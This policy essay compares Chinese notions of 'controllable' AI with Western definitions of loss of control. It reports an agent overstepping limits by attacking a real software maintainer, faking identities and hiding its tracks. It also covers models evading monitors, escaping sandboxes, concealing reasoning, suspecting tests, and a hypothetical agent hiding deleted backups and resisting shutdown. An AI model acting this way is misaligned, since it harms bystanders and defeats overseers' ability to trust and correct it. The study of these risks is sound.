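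The next job is to write the exam. The developer needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it updates weekly, and three banks of questions, which it updates monthly:

- A general bank of at least 2,000 questions covers all 31 risks in the document's annex. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- A refusal bank has at least 500 questions that the model ought to decline. Testers sample at least 300, and the model must decline 95%.
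- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model ought to *answer* covers China's political system, beliefs, culture, history, ethnic groups and heroes, as well as matters such as gender, age and health. Testers again sample at least 300, and the model may decline no more than 5%.

The third bank prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything political. The chatbot has to discuss China's institutions and history, and it has to do so acceptably because its answers to the general bank are graded on content.

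A sample of 300 questions is rather small for such a precise threshold. A model that declines 94% of such questions on average, one point below the standard, would still reach the required 285 refusals by chance in about one test out of four. A company that tests its model repeatedly and reports the best run could have a higher chance of passing. The test can identify a bad model, but it can't reliably distinguish a model just below the threshold from one just above it.

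A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file with the CAC. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The filing includes the company's self-assessment, its rules for data labellers, its keyword list and its test questions, so officials can run their own tests. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. A company building on somebody else's model has to choose one that is already on file. TC260 wrote this as a safety requirement, but it also steers Chinese products away from American models, whose makers haven't filed.

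The developer still has duties after launch. It should employ people to monitor the output, and suspend users who enter illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day. For a chatbot company today, "emergency response" means following two rules. When banned content appears, article 14 of the Measures requires the provider to stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. A separate regulation, in force since November 2025, requires network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours.

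### Which of these duties bind, and which are political?

The Interim Measures are legally binding, and regulators can suspend a service that breaches them. The rules in force since September 2025 that require providers to label AI-generated text, images and sound are also binding, and they rely on a mandatory national standard. The pass rates are only recommended, but companies can't treat them as optional because the CAC checks against them when it decides on a filing.

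China's main statute in the area, the revised Cybersecurity Law, is less specific. Xinhua's commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026; "Strengthen risk awareness, ensure security and controllability") describes the revision as bringing AI into the country's legal system for cybersecurity. The law's new article on AI supports research, computing power and ethical norms, and calls for risk monitoring and supervision. It sets no test for controllability and doesn't use the word "controllable".

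A count of the 31 risks understates the role of politics. Only eight fall under the heading of socialist core values, and some of those, such as terrorism and pornography, would worry regulators anywhere. Nine involve discrimination. The rest are commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, including privacy, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

The refusal bank needs at least 40 questions for each of the eight core-values risks and 20 for each of the nine discrimination risks, which adds up to 320 and 180 of the 500-question minimum. If a developer meets only these minimums, 64% of the refusal test will cover core values and none of it will cover helping someone build a weapon. Under the document's general provisions, developers should be careful with models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and should watch for models that help with malware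 or with biological or chemical weapons. However, the document sets no question bank or pass rate for these risks.

So Colville's view that political security ranks first in Chinese safety standards describes the rules on public chatbots well, but the rules on agents less well.

### Agents: permissions, records and a person who can step in

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry published Implementation Opinions on AI agents. The document's baseline uses "trustworthy" where "controllable" usually appears, but its first basic principle is still "secure and controllable" (安全可控), according to *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* ("Why make rules for AI that does work?"), a commentary on the news site Huanqiu (环球网). In July the Xinhua commentary explained that "trustworthy" means ensuring that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. The officials probably regarded the two words as having nearly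 the same meaning.

Huanqiu's commentary also explains why agents need something different from a keyword filter, which would do little to prevent the harm they can cause. An agent operates a computer directly and calls on other resources, so it needs extensive permissions. Its mistakes can therefore go beyond a chatbot's wrong answers to include wrong trades, misdirected machines and leaks of private data. The commentary cites OpenClaw, an agent that spread widely in 2026 and could launch cyberattacks if given the right prompts.

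Controlling an agent requires three things. Before the agent starts, somebody decides which files, accounts and tools it may access. While it runs, the system keeps a record so that an investigator can later reconstruct what it did and on whose authority. A person must also be able to interrupt it or take over. For example, an agent that books train tickets might have access to a calendar and one payment card with a spending limit, log every purchase, and ask before it buys anything non-refundable. If it goes wrong, the owner can withdraw its access to the card.

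Chinese texts contain these pieces, but not all in one place. The Huanqiu commentary identifies high permissions as the danger. Zhang asks for intensive monitoring, audit trails (留痕审计) and a "human backstop" (人工兜底) for all kinds of high-risk systems. According to the World Internet Conference, TC260's ethics guideline, released in the same month as the agent document, covers the development, provision and use of AI applications and stresses human leadership over them. The 2021 norms include the right to halt a system at any time. An engineer could turn these into a decent specification, though much of it would rest on advice and commentary.

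Two related sets of rules are stricter. Under ethics review measures in force since December 2023, research on highly autonomous decision systems needs a second review by outside experts if the systems will operate where safety or health is at risk. The same annex lists algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, so it covers both political concerns and concerns about autonomous machines. For human-like companion chatbots, the CAC's draft rules of December 2025 required a person to take over the conversation when a user talks of suicide. This human intervention was meant to protect vulnerable users rather than to control a disobedient machine.

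The lawyer Sarah Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, groups the agent document with the new rules on ethics and on human-like AI, and sees a shift from broad principles towards detailed, operational rules. That seems right for the other two, but the agent document is a set of policy "opinions", and much of it is encouragement. It calls for lower barriers to building agents, a more open ecosystem, new standards and industry self-discipline. Tang (2026), in *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents*, says its purpose is to promote agents and advance AI Plus. The government wants agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration next year, so it has an obvious reason not to require a permit for each one. It also has a reason to care about control, because a widely used agent that emptied bank accounts would set the programme back.

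Just over two weeks before the agent document appeared, China's foreign investment review office blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* takes this as a sign that Beijing now treats agents as strategically sensitive. The decision was about national control of the company, a different issue from user control of the software, which the May document addresses.

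The table gives one document and one duty for each sense of "controllable" in Chinese AI policy.

| Sense | Document | Duty | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic supply | April 2025 Politburo readout (自主可控) | Develop high-end chips and basic software in China | Political instruction to officials and state bodies |
| Content | TC260's 2024 document on generative AI | Make the model decline at least 95% of the questions it should refuse | Recommended, but the CAC checks it before launch |
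| System security | 2019 governance principles (安全可控) | Make systems resist interference and open them to audit | Advisory |
| Human intervention | 2021 ethical norms (可控可信) | Let people halt an AI system at any time | Advisory |

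## What do Western governments and researchers mean by "loss of control"?

Western writers on AI safety mostly worry about the last sense in that table, whether people can stop a machine, and they call the failure "loss of control". Depending on the definition, the phrase can describe a misbehaving program that someone switches off within the hour or the end of human civilisation.

### Five definitions

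The most widely accepted definition is in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science chaired by Yoshua Bengio and supported by about thirty governments. In the February 2026 edition, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. A system that someone shuts down after a few hours out of control doesn't meet this definition. According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review by miclchen, the edition's contributors judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk but were improving at relevant skills such as working on their own.

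The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. According to CSET, companies that follow the Code must always assess this risk, along with those of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law. The European Commission said in a press release, quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS International, that the Act requires developers to assess and mitigate "risks related to loss of control over the model".

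California's legislators were more specific about harm. Loss of control appears in the findings that introduce their 2025 law on frontier AI, next to AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The operative definition in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) instead refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one form of "catastrophic risk". This counts only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident would help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that copied itself to a stranger's server and did nothing there would probably fall outside the definition.

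The words "or user" make the Californian definition odd in another way. If a user tricks a model into ignoring its developer's safety rules, the model has arguably evaded the developer's control, but it is still under the user's control because it is doing exactly what the user wants.

California sets a lower threshold for events that have already happened. Developers must report a loss of control within 15 days if it results in injury or major property damage, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

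The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and is co-chaired by Bengio, published a broader definition in September 2026. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), which announces the panel's first brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct ...". If failing at any one of the three is enough, the definition is very broad, much like the Tsinghua glossary's definition of 失控. The panel's definition doesn't require the failure to be permanent or to hurt anyone.

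*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 study from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, grades loss of control by level, which can avoid the argument about where to draw a single line. At level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures don't work, and people suffer harm at scale with few ways to contain it.

| Definition | Who loses control? | Must the loss be lasting? | Must there be serious harm? |
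|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Everyone | Yes | No |
| EU Code, by Samwald and colleagues | Humans | No | No |
| SB 53, by the California Legislature | The developer or user | No | Yes, above a fixed threshold |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Humans | No | No |
| Institute for Security and Technology, level 5 | Not stated | Largely, because correction fails | Yes |

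Under a loose definition, people can announce a loss of control so often that others stop paying attention, while a strict definition might force a regulator to wait until it is too late to act.

### How a system could escape

In the announcement by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio names three conditions for loss of control. The system has a "misaligned" goal, meaning one that its makers didn't intend, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings leave it free to do so. A misaligned goal needn't be anything as dramatic as wanting to rule the world. Developers train an agent partly by rewarding it for finishing tasks, and what it learns to pursue may differ from what they had in mind. If a grader checks only whether a test passes, the agent may learn to make tests pass by any available means. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*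 describes models doing this sort of thing in every one of its capability evaluations. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government that tests frontier models.)

An ordinary goal can lead an AI agent to conceal what it has done. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its cloud computing bill, and the agent does so by deleting backups. If the engineers notice, they will restore the backups and the bill will go back up. An agent that can predict this has a reason to leave the deletions out of its report, even if it has no desire to deceive anyone and no fear of being switched off. The same reasoning can lead it to resist being corrected or shut down, because either could stop it from keeping the bill low.

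At this stage the engineers can still revoke the agent's passwords. The problem is much worse if the agent has acquired money, other people's credentials, or the computing power to run a copy of itself, because switching off the original no longer solves it. The International AI Safety Report's phrase about having no clear path to regaining control applies to this second case.

Defenders can interrupt this sequence at any point by fixing the goal, catching the concealment or restricting access. A copy of a frontier model also needs a lot of expensive hardware, which is difficult to steal unnoticed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged in June that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for current models. There is now plenty of evidence that models pursue unintended goals and some that they conceal what they do, but far less that they can prevent people from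 regaining control.

### Losing control without any disobedience

People could also give control away. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, as models come to influence more social and economic decisions.

For example, a hospital might let software suggest staff rotas, then approve the suggestions automatically, and eventually stop employing anyone who knows how to draw up a rota. Each decision saves money and looks sensible. Ten years later the managers can still switch the software off, but doing so would leave the wards without staff. If banks, ministries and armies do the same with more important decisions, a society could stop really making its own decisions, even though its AI systems had always followed instructions.

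The legal definitions don't fit this case well. The hospital can direct, modify and shut down its software, so it keeps every ability the EU Code mentions, and nothing has "evaded" anyone as SB 53 requires. The remedies also differ. Sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what an agent can reach) and monitors are of little use against gradual dependence, while training people to do the work by hand would do nothing about an agent that conceals its actions. The 2026 experiments below all concern agents that overstep their instructions, so they are evidence only about sudden loss of control.

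### The attack of July 2026

In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. An agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do at their best.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

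In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

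This behaviour had started on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitor watching the agents as they worked.

AISI accepts part of the blame because its instructions in some runs wrongly implied that the task couldn't be solved by permitted means, and it hadn't told the agent to leave outsiders alone. However, the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

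The model may have thought the maintainer was fictional, since it had called its targets "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this at AISI. They took the summary of its own work that the model was using just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools, so that nobody could get hurt.

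After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually admit, if asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it still attacked or prepared to attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still attacked or prepared to attack in 3 of 25 runs.

The model often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was fictional. Its most common argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence, although the date really was 2026. Every argument that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks causes it, though they had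 little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

They also built 100 simulated scenarios to test how general the problem was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because it wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. It might act differently if it believed the internet was real, though attacking an uninvolved party would break the rules of the exercise either way.

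Whether the July episode was a loss of control depends on the definition. It wasn't under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the staff regained control within an hour of noticing. It also fell far short of SB 53's threshold for harm. It probably was under the UN panel's definition, since for three days nobody reliably directed or constrained the agent. The agent pursued its task by unapproved means, hid what it was doing and acquired accounts, but no agent tried to break out of its sandbox, and all of them stopped when AISI terminated the runs.

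It is also unclear how rare such behaviour is. After four earlier incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other internal activity. All four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found no further case as severe. This suggests that serious incidents are very rare overall. But the search relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, and the rate in AISI's much harder test was one in five.

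### Models that suspect a test

The drop from 60% to almost nothing in newer Claude models would be very good news if it came from better training. But Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (one that checks whether a model behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so far more often.

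UK AISI returned to this problem in December with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reported that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, that the evaluators were reading it. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised the report's figures the next day.

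In another experiment, AISI asked models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. However, it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

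Models can also hide more of their reasoning if they don't need to write it down. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve only six-minute problems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the relevant properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

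A model that suspects it is being tested has not escaped anyone's control, and it may not act on the suspicion. Anthropic has tried to measure how often models do act on it by looking at their internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

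In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models. This result is more reassuring the less the models' behavior depends on whether they think they are being watched, which is difficult to establish with another test. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the labs quickly locked down their agents after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what models can do.

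### The argument among Western experts

Some Western researchers think loss of control could kill everyone. MIRI, the nonprofit that collects Chinese statements on the subject, has argued this for years. In 2023 Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio's warnings have since become more urgent. In a September 2026 AFP interview (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times), he said humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs guardrails like those for nuclear arms. A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called uncontrolled AI an unprecedented threat.

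The UN panel that Bengio co-chairs is more careful. Its brief concerns the other incident of that July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. This appears to be the break-in that Xue Lan's column opens with. Wright (2026) reports in *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* that the incident showed that agents with a seemingly benign task can set dangerous sub-goals of their own. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that systems will stay controllable.

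Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the extinction camp about how quickly AI will change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect people and organisations, which change slowly, to determine how fast its effects arrive. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

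A lot depends on whether an AI system would need anyone's cooperation to become powerful. If it has to wait for banks, companies and governments to give it responsibilities, slow institutions would delay it. If it can take what it needs by hacking, they would delay it much less. The July attack partly supports each side. Mythos 5 targeted a stranger's software project without permission, but an ordinary human review stopped it. AISI thought the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

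Governments often prefer to talk about national security. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and a few months later the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. In a factsheet on AISI's work, the UK government emphasises coordination with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. After the July attack, AISI's main advice to businesses was to get the basics of cybersecurity right, which is sensible but treats a disobedient agent much like any other hacker. British politicians also talk about human control, as the prime minister, Andy Burnham, did in November 2026.

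The British institute's change of name from "AI Safety Institute" to "AI Security Institute" barely shows in Chinese. Phoenix calls it 人工智能安全研究所, which would translate either name equally well because 安全 means both "safety" and "security".

### Who controls, and who controls them?

The Western texts are fairly clear on most of the four questions. The thing to control is an AI system's behaviour, and the feared failure is that nobody can direct or stop the system. Developers have most of the duties. They must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents to the state, which acts as the regulator. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use only in-house. China's rules for public chatbots don't cover such models.

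The definitions are least clear about who has control. SB 53 names the developer or the user, while the other texts mostly refer to "humans" or "anyone" without specifying which humans. If one company, general or president had complete command of a superhuman system, this would not be a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because someone would still control the system, though people living under that president might disagree. A separate Western debate covers concentrated power, and Bengio's calls for treaties and democratic safeguards are partly about that, but the definitions of loss of control don't address it.

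They also barely cover bystanders, or cases where the state itself is the operator. In July 2026 a government institute ran the agent, which a private company had built. A software maintainer who had never agreed to take part had to work out that the strangers urging them to accept the code did not exist.

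## Do Chinese leaders also fear that AI could escape human control?

Chinese officials have warned publicly since at least July 2023 that AI might escape human control. On 18 July, at the UN Security Council's first discussion of AI, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, proposed five principles. The second was 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), a phrase Chinese regulators had earlier applied to routers and servers. Zhang applied it to human control of AI. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) called on countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", that machines do not kill people on their own initiative, and that people can "press the stop button at critical moments".

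That passage answers the four questions better than most later Chinese texts. In it, humanity controls AI throughout the technology's life cycle, and the feared failure is a machine that nobody can stop. The duty falls on states and on leading technology companies, which should avoid risky technology that might do serious harm. Zhang also complained that "a certain developed country" was obstructing other countries' technology, but made that complaint under a separate principle about fairness.

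In the UN's Chinese record of the meeting, Ambassador Zhang spoke of risks 超出人类掌控 ("beyond human control") and compared AI without ethics to 脱缰的野马, a wild horse that has slipped its reins, but he did not use the word 失控 ("loss of control"). The American delegate talked about misuse, human rights and a human chain of command for military AI, and did not mention systems that nobody could stop.

The gravest warning came from Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist whom the Council had invited to brief it. According to the English record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), Zeng said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. Part of the danger, in Zeng's view, was that existing AI had no real understanding of anything, so a system could exploit human weaknesses without knowing what death meant. Zeng added that nobody had given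 superintelligence a practical reason to protect people, and that finding one might take decades. These were Zeng's personal views. Zhang thanked Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for insights that deserved attention, which did not amount to agreeing with them.

Three months later Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). The science ministry's expert committee had already used the phrase in its 2021 ethical norms, so the Initiative mainly carried it into foreign policy. In a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI (*中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*), China cited the Initiative, asked for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"), and said that people must control the relevant weapon systems. The worry there is that commanders will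 hand decisions to machines, which can happen even when the machines work perfectly.

### From a footnote to a principle

In September 2024, the standards committee TC260 warned in version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The committee listed this risk last, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes in people's views about jobs and having children.

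TC260 proposed only limited remedies. For ethical risks as a group, it said developers should filter data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI in government, critical infrastructure and public safety should have emergency controls. Elsewhere it suggested that the authorities register systems above some threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. This could matter a great deal for runaway AI, but TC260 didn't specify the threshold.

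The English text of version 1.0 also uses the phrase "loss of control" in a different entry, which lists it with "interruption" and poorer performance as problems that attackers or careless users might cause in AI used in finance, energy or transport. An example would be a self-driving car that skids because somebody tampered with its software.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers the subject at greater length. TC260 added a new governing principle, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control"). It requires that technology develop in a way that is 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable, controllable"), that the authorities strictly prevent 失控 ("loss of control") that threatens human survival, and that AI always remain under human control. Tsinghua CISS reproduces the sentence in both languages. The sentence is the best evidence that the people who write China's AI guidance connect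 the official formula 安全、可靠、可控 with runaway AI, because it contains both and states a purpose.

TC260 also rewrote the takeover scenario. It now said that nobody can rule out a sudden leap in AI's intelligence beyond what anyone expected. The system might then obtain resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek outside power, creating the risk of "vying with humanity for control", as Jiang (2025) translates it in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. The new version is more hedged about whether this will happen, but more alarming about how little warning there might be.

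The Chinese text of the takeover passage doesn't contain 失控 ("loss of control"). Its heading is 脱离人类控制 ("breaking away from human control"). TC260 used 失控 for the general principle and for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Searching version 2.0 for 失控 would therefore find the passage on weapons but miss the one on AI that copies itself.

### What version 2.0 asks developers to do

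The measures are more specific than before. Developers should regularly test whether their models could pose a risk of 失控. At critical stages they should build in human control so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations" they should have circuit breakers and "one-click control", according to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model during research, and should keep logs once it is running.

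A circuit breaker is useful only while the operator can still reach the system. If an agent used stolen credentials to rent a server and started a copy of itself there, the circuit breaker would stop the original but not the copy. The measure would therefore work in the early part of TC260's scenario but fail once the system had copied itself. Testing before release would help more, since it could catch the ability to copy before anyone needed a circuit breaker. But TC260 did not specify a test or a passing score, although it had done so for chatbots in 2024.

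Self-awareness may also be the wrong warning sign. The scenario's heading puts the awakening of self-awareness before the escape from control. But the agent that attacked a software maintainer in July 2026 hid its tracks without, as far as anyone knows, being self-aware, so an inspector checking for self-awareness would have passed it.

TC260 did create a way of ranking dangers. Version 2.0 has five levels, from low to extremely serious, and a system's level depends on where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the ranking into a formal standard.

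The Framework has fairly high standing for non-binding advice. The CAC guided the work, and Alibaba, Huawei and leading research institutes contributed. The CAC's website also published a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who argued that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and called this a "major leap".

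### Xi's speech of July 2026, sentence by sentence

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai before an audience that included several foreign leaders and the UN secretary-general. The official bilingual text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), mentions control in three places: the second of his four proposals to other countries, a passage on China's own record, and the closing paragraph.

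The second proposal opens with a call to strengthen awareness of risk and "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" (确保安全可控). The phrase alone could refer to anything from chips to chatbots. Xi narrows it a little in the next sentence by saying that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity", which suggests control by the people who use it.

Xi then asks countries to take seriously AI's 内生和衍生风险, officially translated as "inherent and secondary risks". These look like technical terms. TC260's version 2.0 sorts risks into three groups: those inherent in the technology (内生), those that come from applying it, and those that derive (衍生) from its wide use. Xi names the first and last groups, and covers the middle one a few words later by mentioning abuse and malicious use. If the speechwriters had TC260's list in mind, "secondary" is a misleading translation, because TC260 put AI that breaks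 away from human control in the derived group, along with job losses and the electricity demand of data centres. The inherent group has more ordinary problems, such as opaque models and false answers.

In the main sentence of the speech, Xi says that countries should build systems of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, hold the line on security, prevent abuse, and "ensure that AI is always under human control". This is the closest he comes in the speech to Zhang Jun's stop button. The word translated as "human", 人类, can mean "humans" or "humanity", which leaves open whether a company, a government or the UN would be in charge. The sentence also doesn't make clear which failure Xi has in mind, because the danger he names just before human control is abuse, and a person abusing AI has it under control.

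Xi ends the proposal by asking countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. This is clearly aimed at American restrictions on chip sales. In 2023 Zhang had kept that complaint separate from his remarks about a stop button. Xi puts it in the same paragraph as human control, and the word 安全 ("safety" or "security") covers both.

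Later, Xi says that China keeps improving its laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines to ensure that AI is 安全、可靠、可控, so that "this fine steed of AI" runs both fast and steadily. Zhang compared AI to a wild horse, while Xi's image suggests a horse with a rider, though he doesn't say who the rider is. The official translation is "safe, secure and controllable". The translators may have rendered 安全 as both "safe" and "secure" and left out 可靠 ("reliable"), or they may have considered "secure" close enough to 可靠.

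The official translators made a more serious change to the beginning of that sentence. In Chinese, Xi says that China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). In the official English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which suggests that it puts safety first rather than balancing it against growth. Elsewhere, Xi asks how to guarantee 安全 once algorithms take part in decisions. The official translators chose "security" there, while *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, an unofficial version translated by the model Claude and edited by the newsletter Sinocism, has "safety".

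Near the end, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures for 防范失控, "to forestall loss of control". The official English translation uses "constantly refine", which drops the link between the speed of AI's progress and the urgency of improving the measures. Xi does not specify here who might lose control or what the measures are, though "improve" implies that some already exist.

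| Phrase in the speech | Who controls? | What is controlled? | Which failure is feared? | What duty follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 安全可控 | Not stated | AI | Not stated | Be more aware of risk |
| 内生和衍生风险 (inherent and secondary risks) | Not stated | The risks that AI creates | Open; perhaps TC260's list | Take them seriously |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 (always under human control) | Humans, with no particular person or body named | AI | Abuse, and perhaps escape | Build laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response |
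| 安全、可靠、可控 | China's lawmakers and regulators, by implication | AI in China | Not stated | Keep improving laws, policies and norms |
| 防范失控 (forestall loss of control) | Not stated | AI, from the context | Loss of control, undefined | Improve the measures as the technology speeds up |

Xi's phrase 防范失控 is identical to the second half of the principle that TC260 had added ten months earlier, where 失控 refers to a loss of control that threatens human survival. This is the best clue to what Xi means by 失控, so he is most likely referring to AI escaping human control. His phrase could also include weapons knowledge, since TC260 used 失控 for that too.

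The sentence was easy to miss in English. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a long summary of the speech that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same day, left it out but kept "always under human control". Summaries often omit closing paragraphs, so the ministry probably wasn't trying to hide the sentence, but the omission does suggest that it didn't consider 失控 the main point.

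### A military lawyer defines 失控

Officials had not defined 失控, so the scholar Li Qiang tried to in an entry of December 2025, the source of the broad definition quoted at the start. Li, who shares a name with China's premier, directs the Military Law Institute at China University of Political Science and Law and belongs to the Tsinghua centre's working group on AI terms. The entry starts from the opposite word, 控制 (control), which means commanding something and keeping it within limits. A technical text that Li cites adds that the controller must be able to assess the thing accurately and correct it along the way. The definition is broad because 失控 covers anything that falls short of this.

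Li then adds cases from other documents. In one, from a white paper on AI agents, an agent leaves its planned course because its objectives don't match what people wanted or its resources are badly managed, and causes unpredictable physical results. Another, from version 2.0, is the spread of weapons knowledge.

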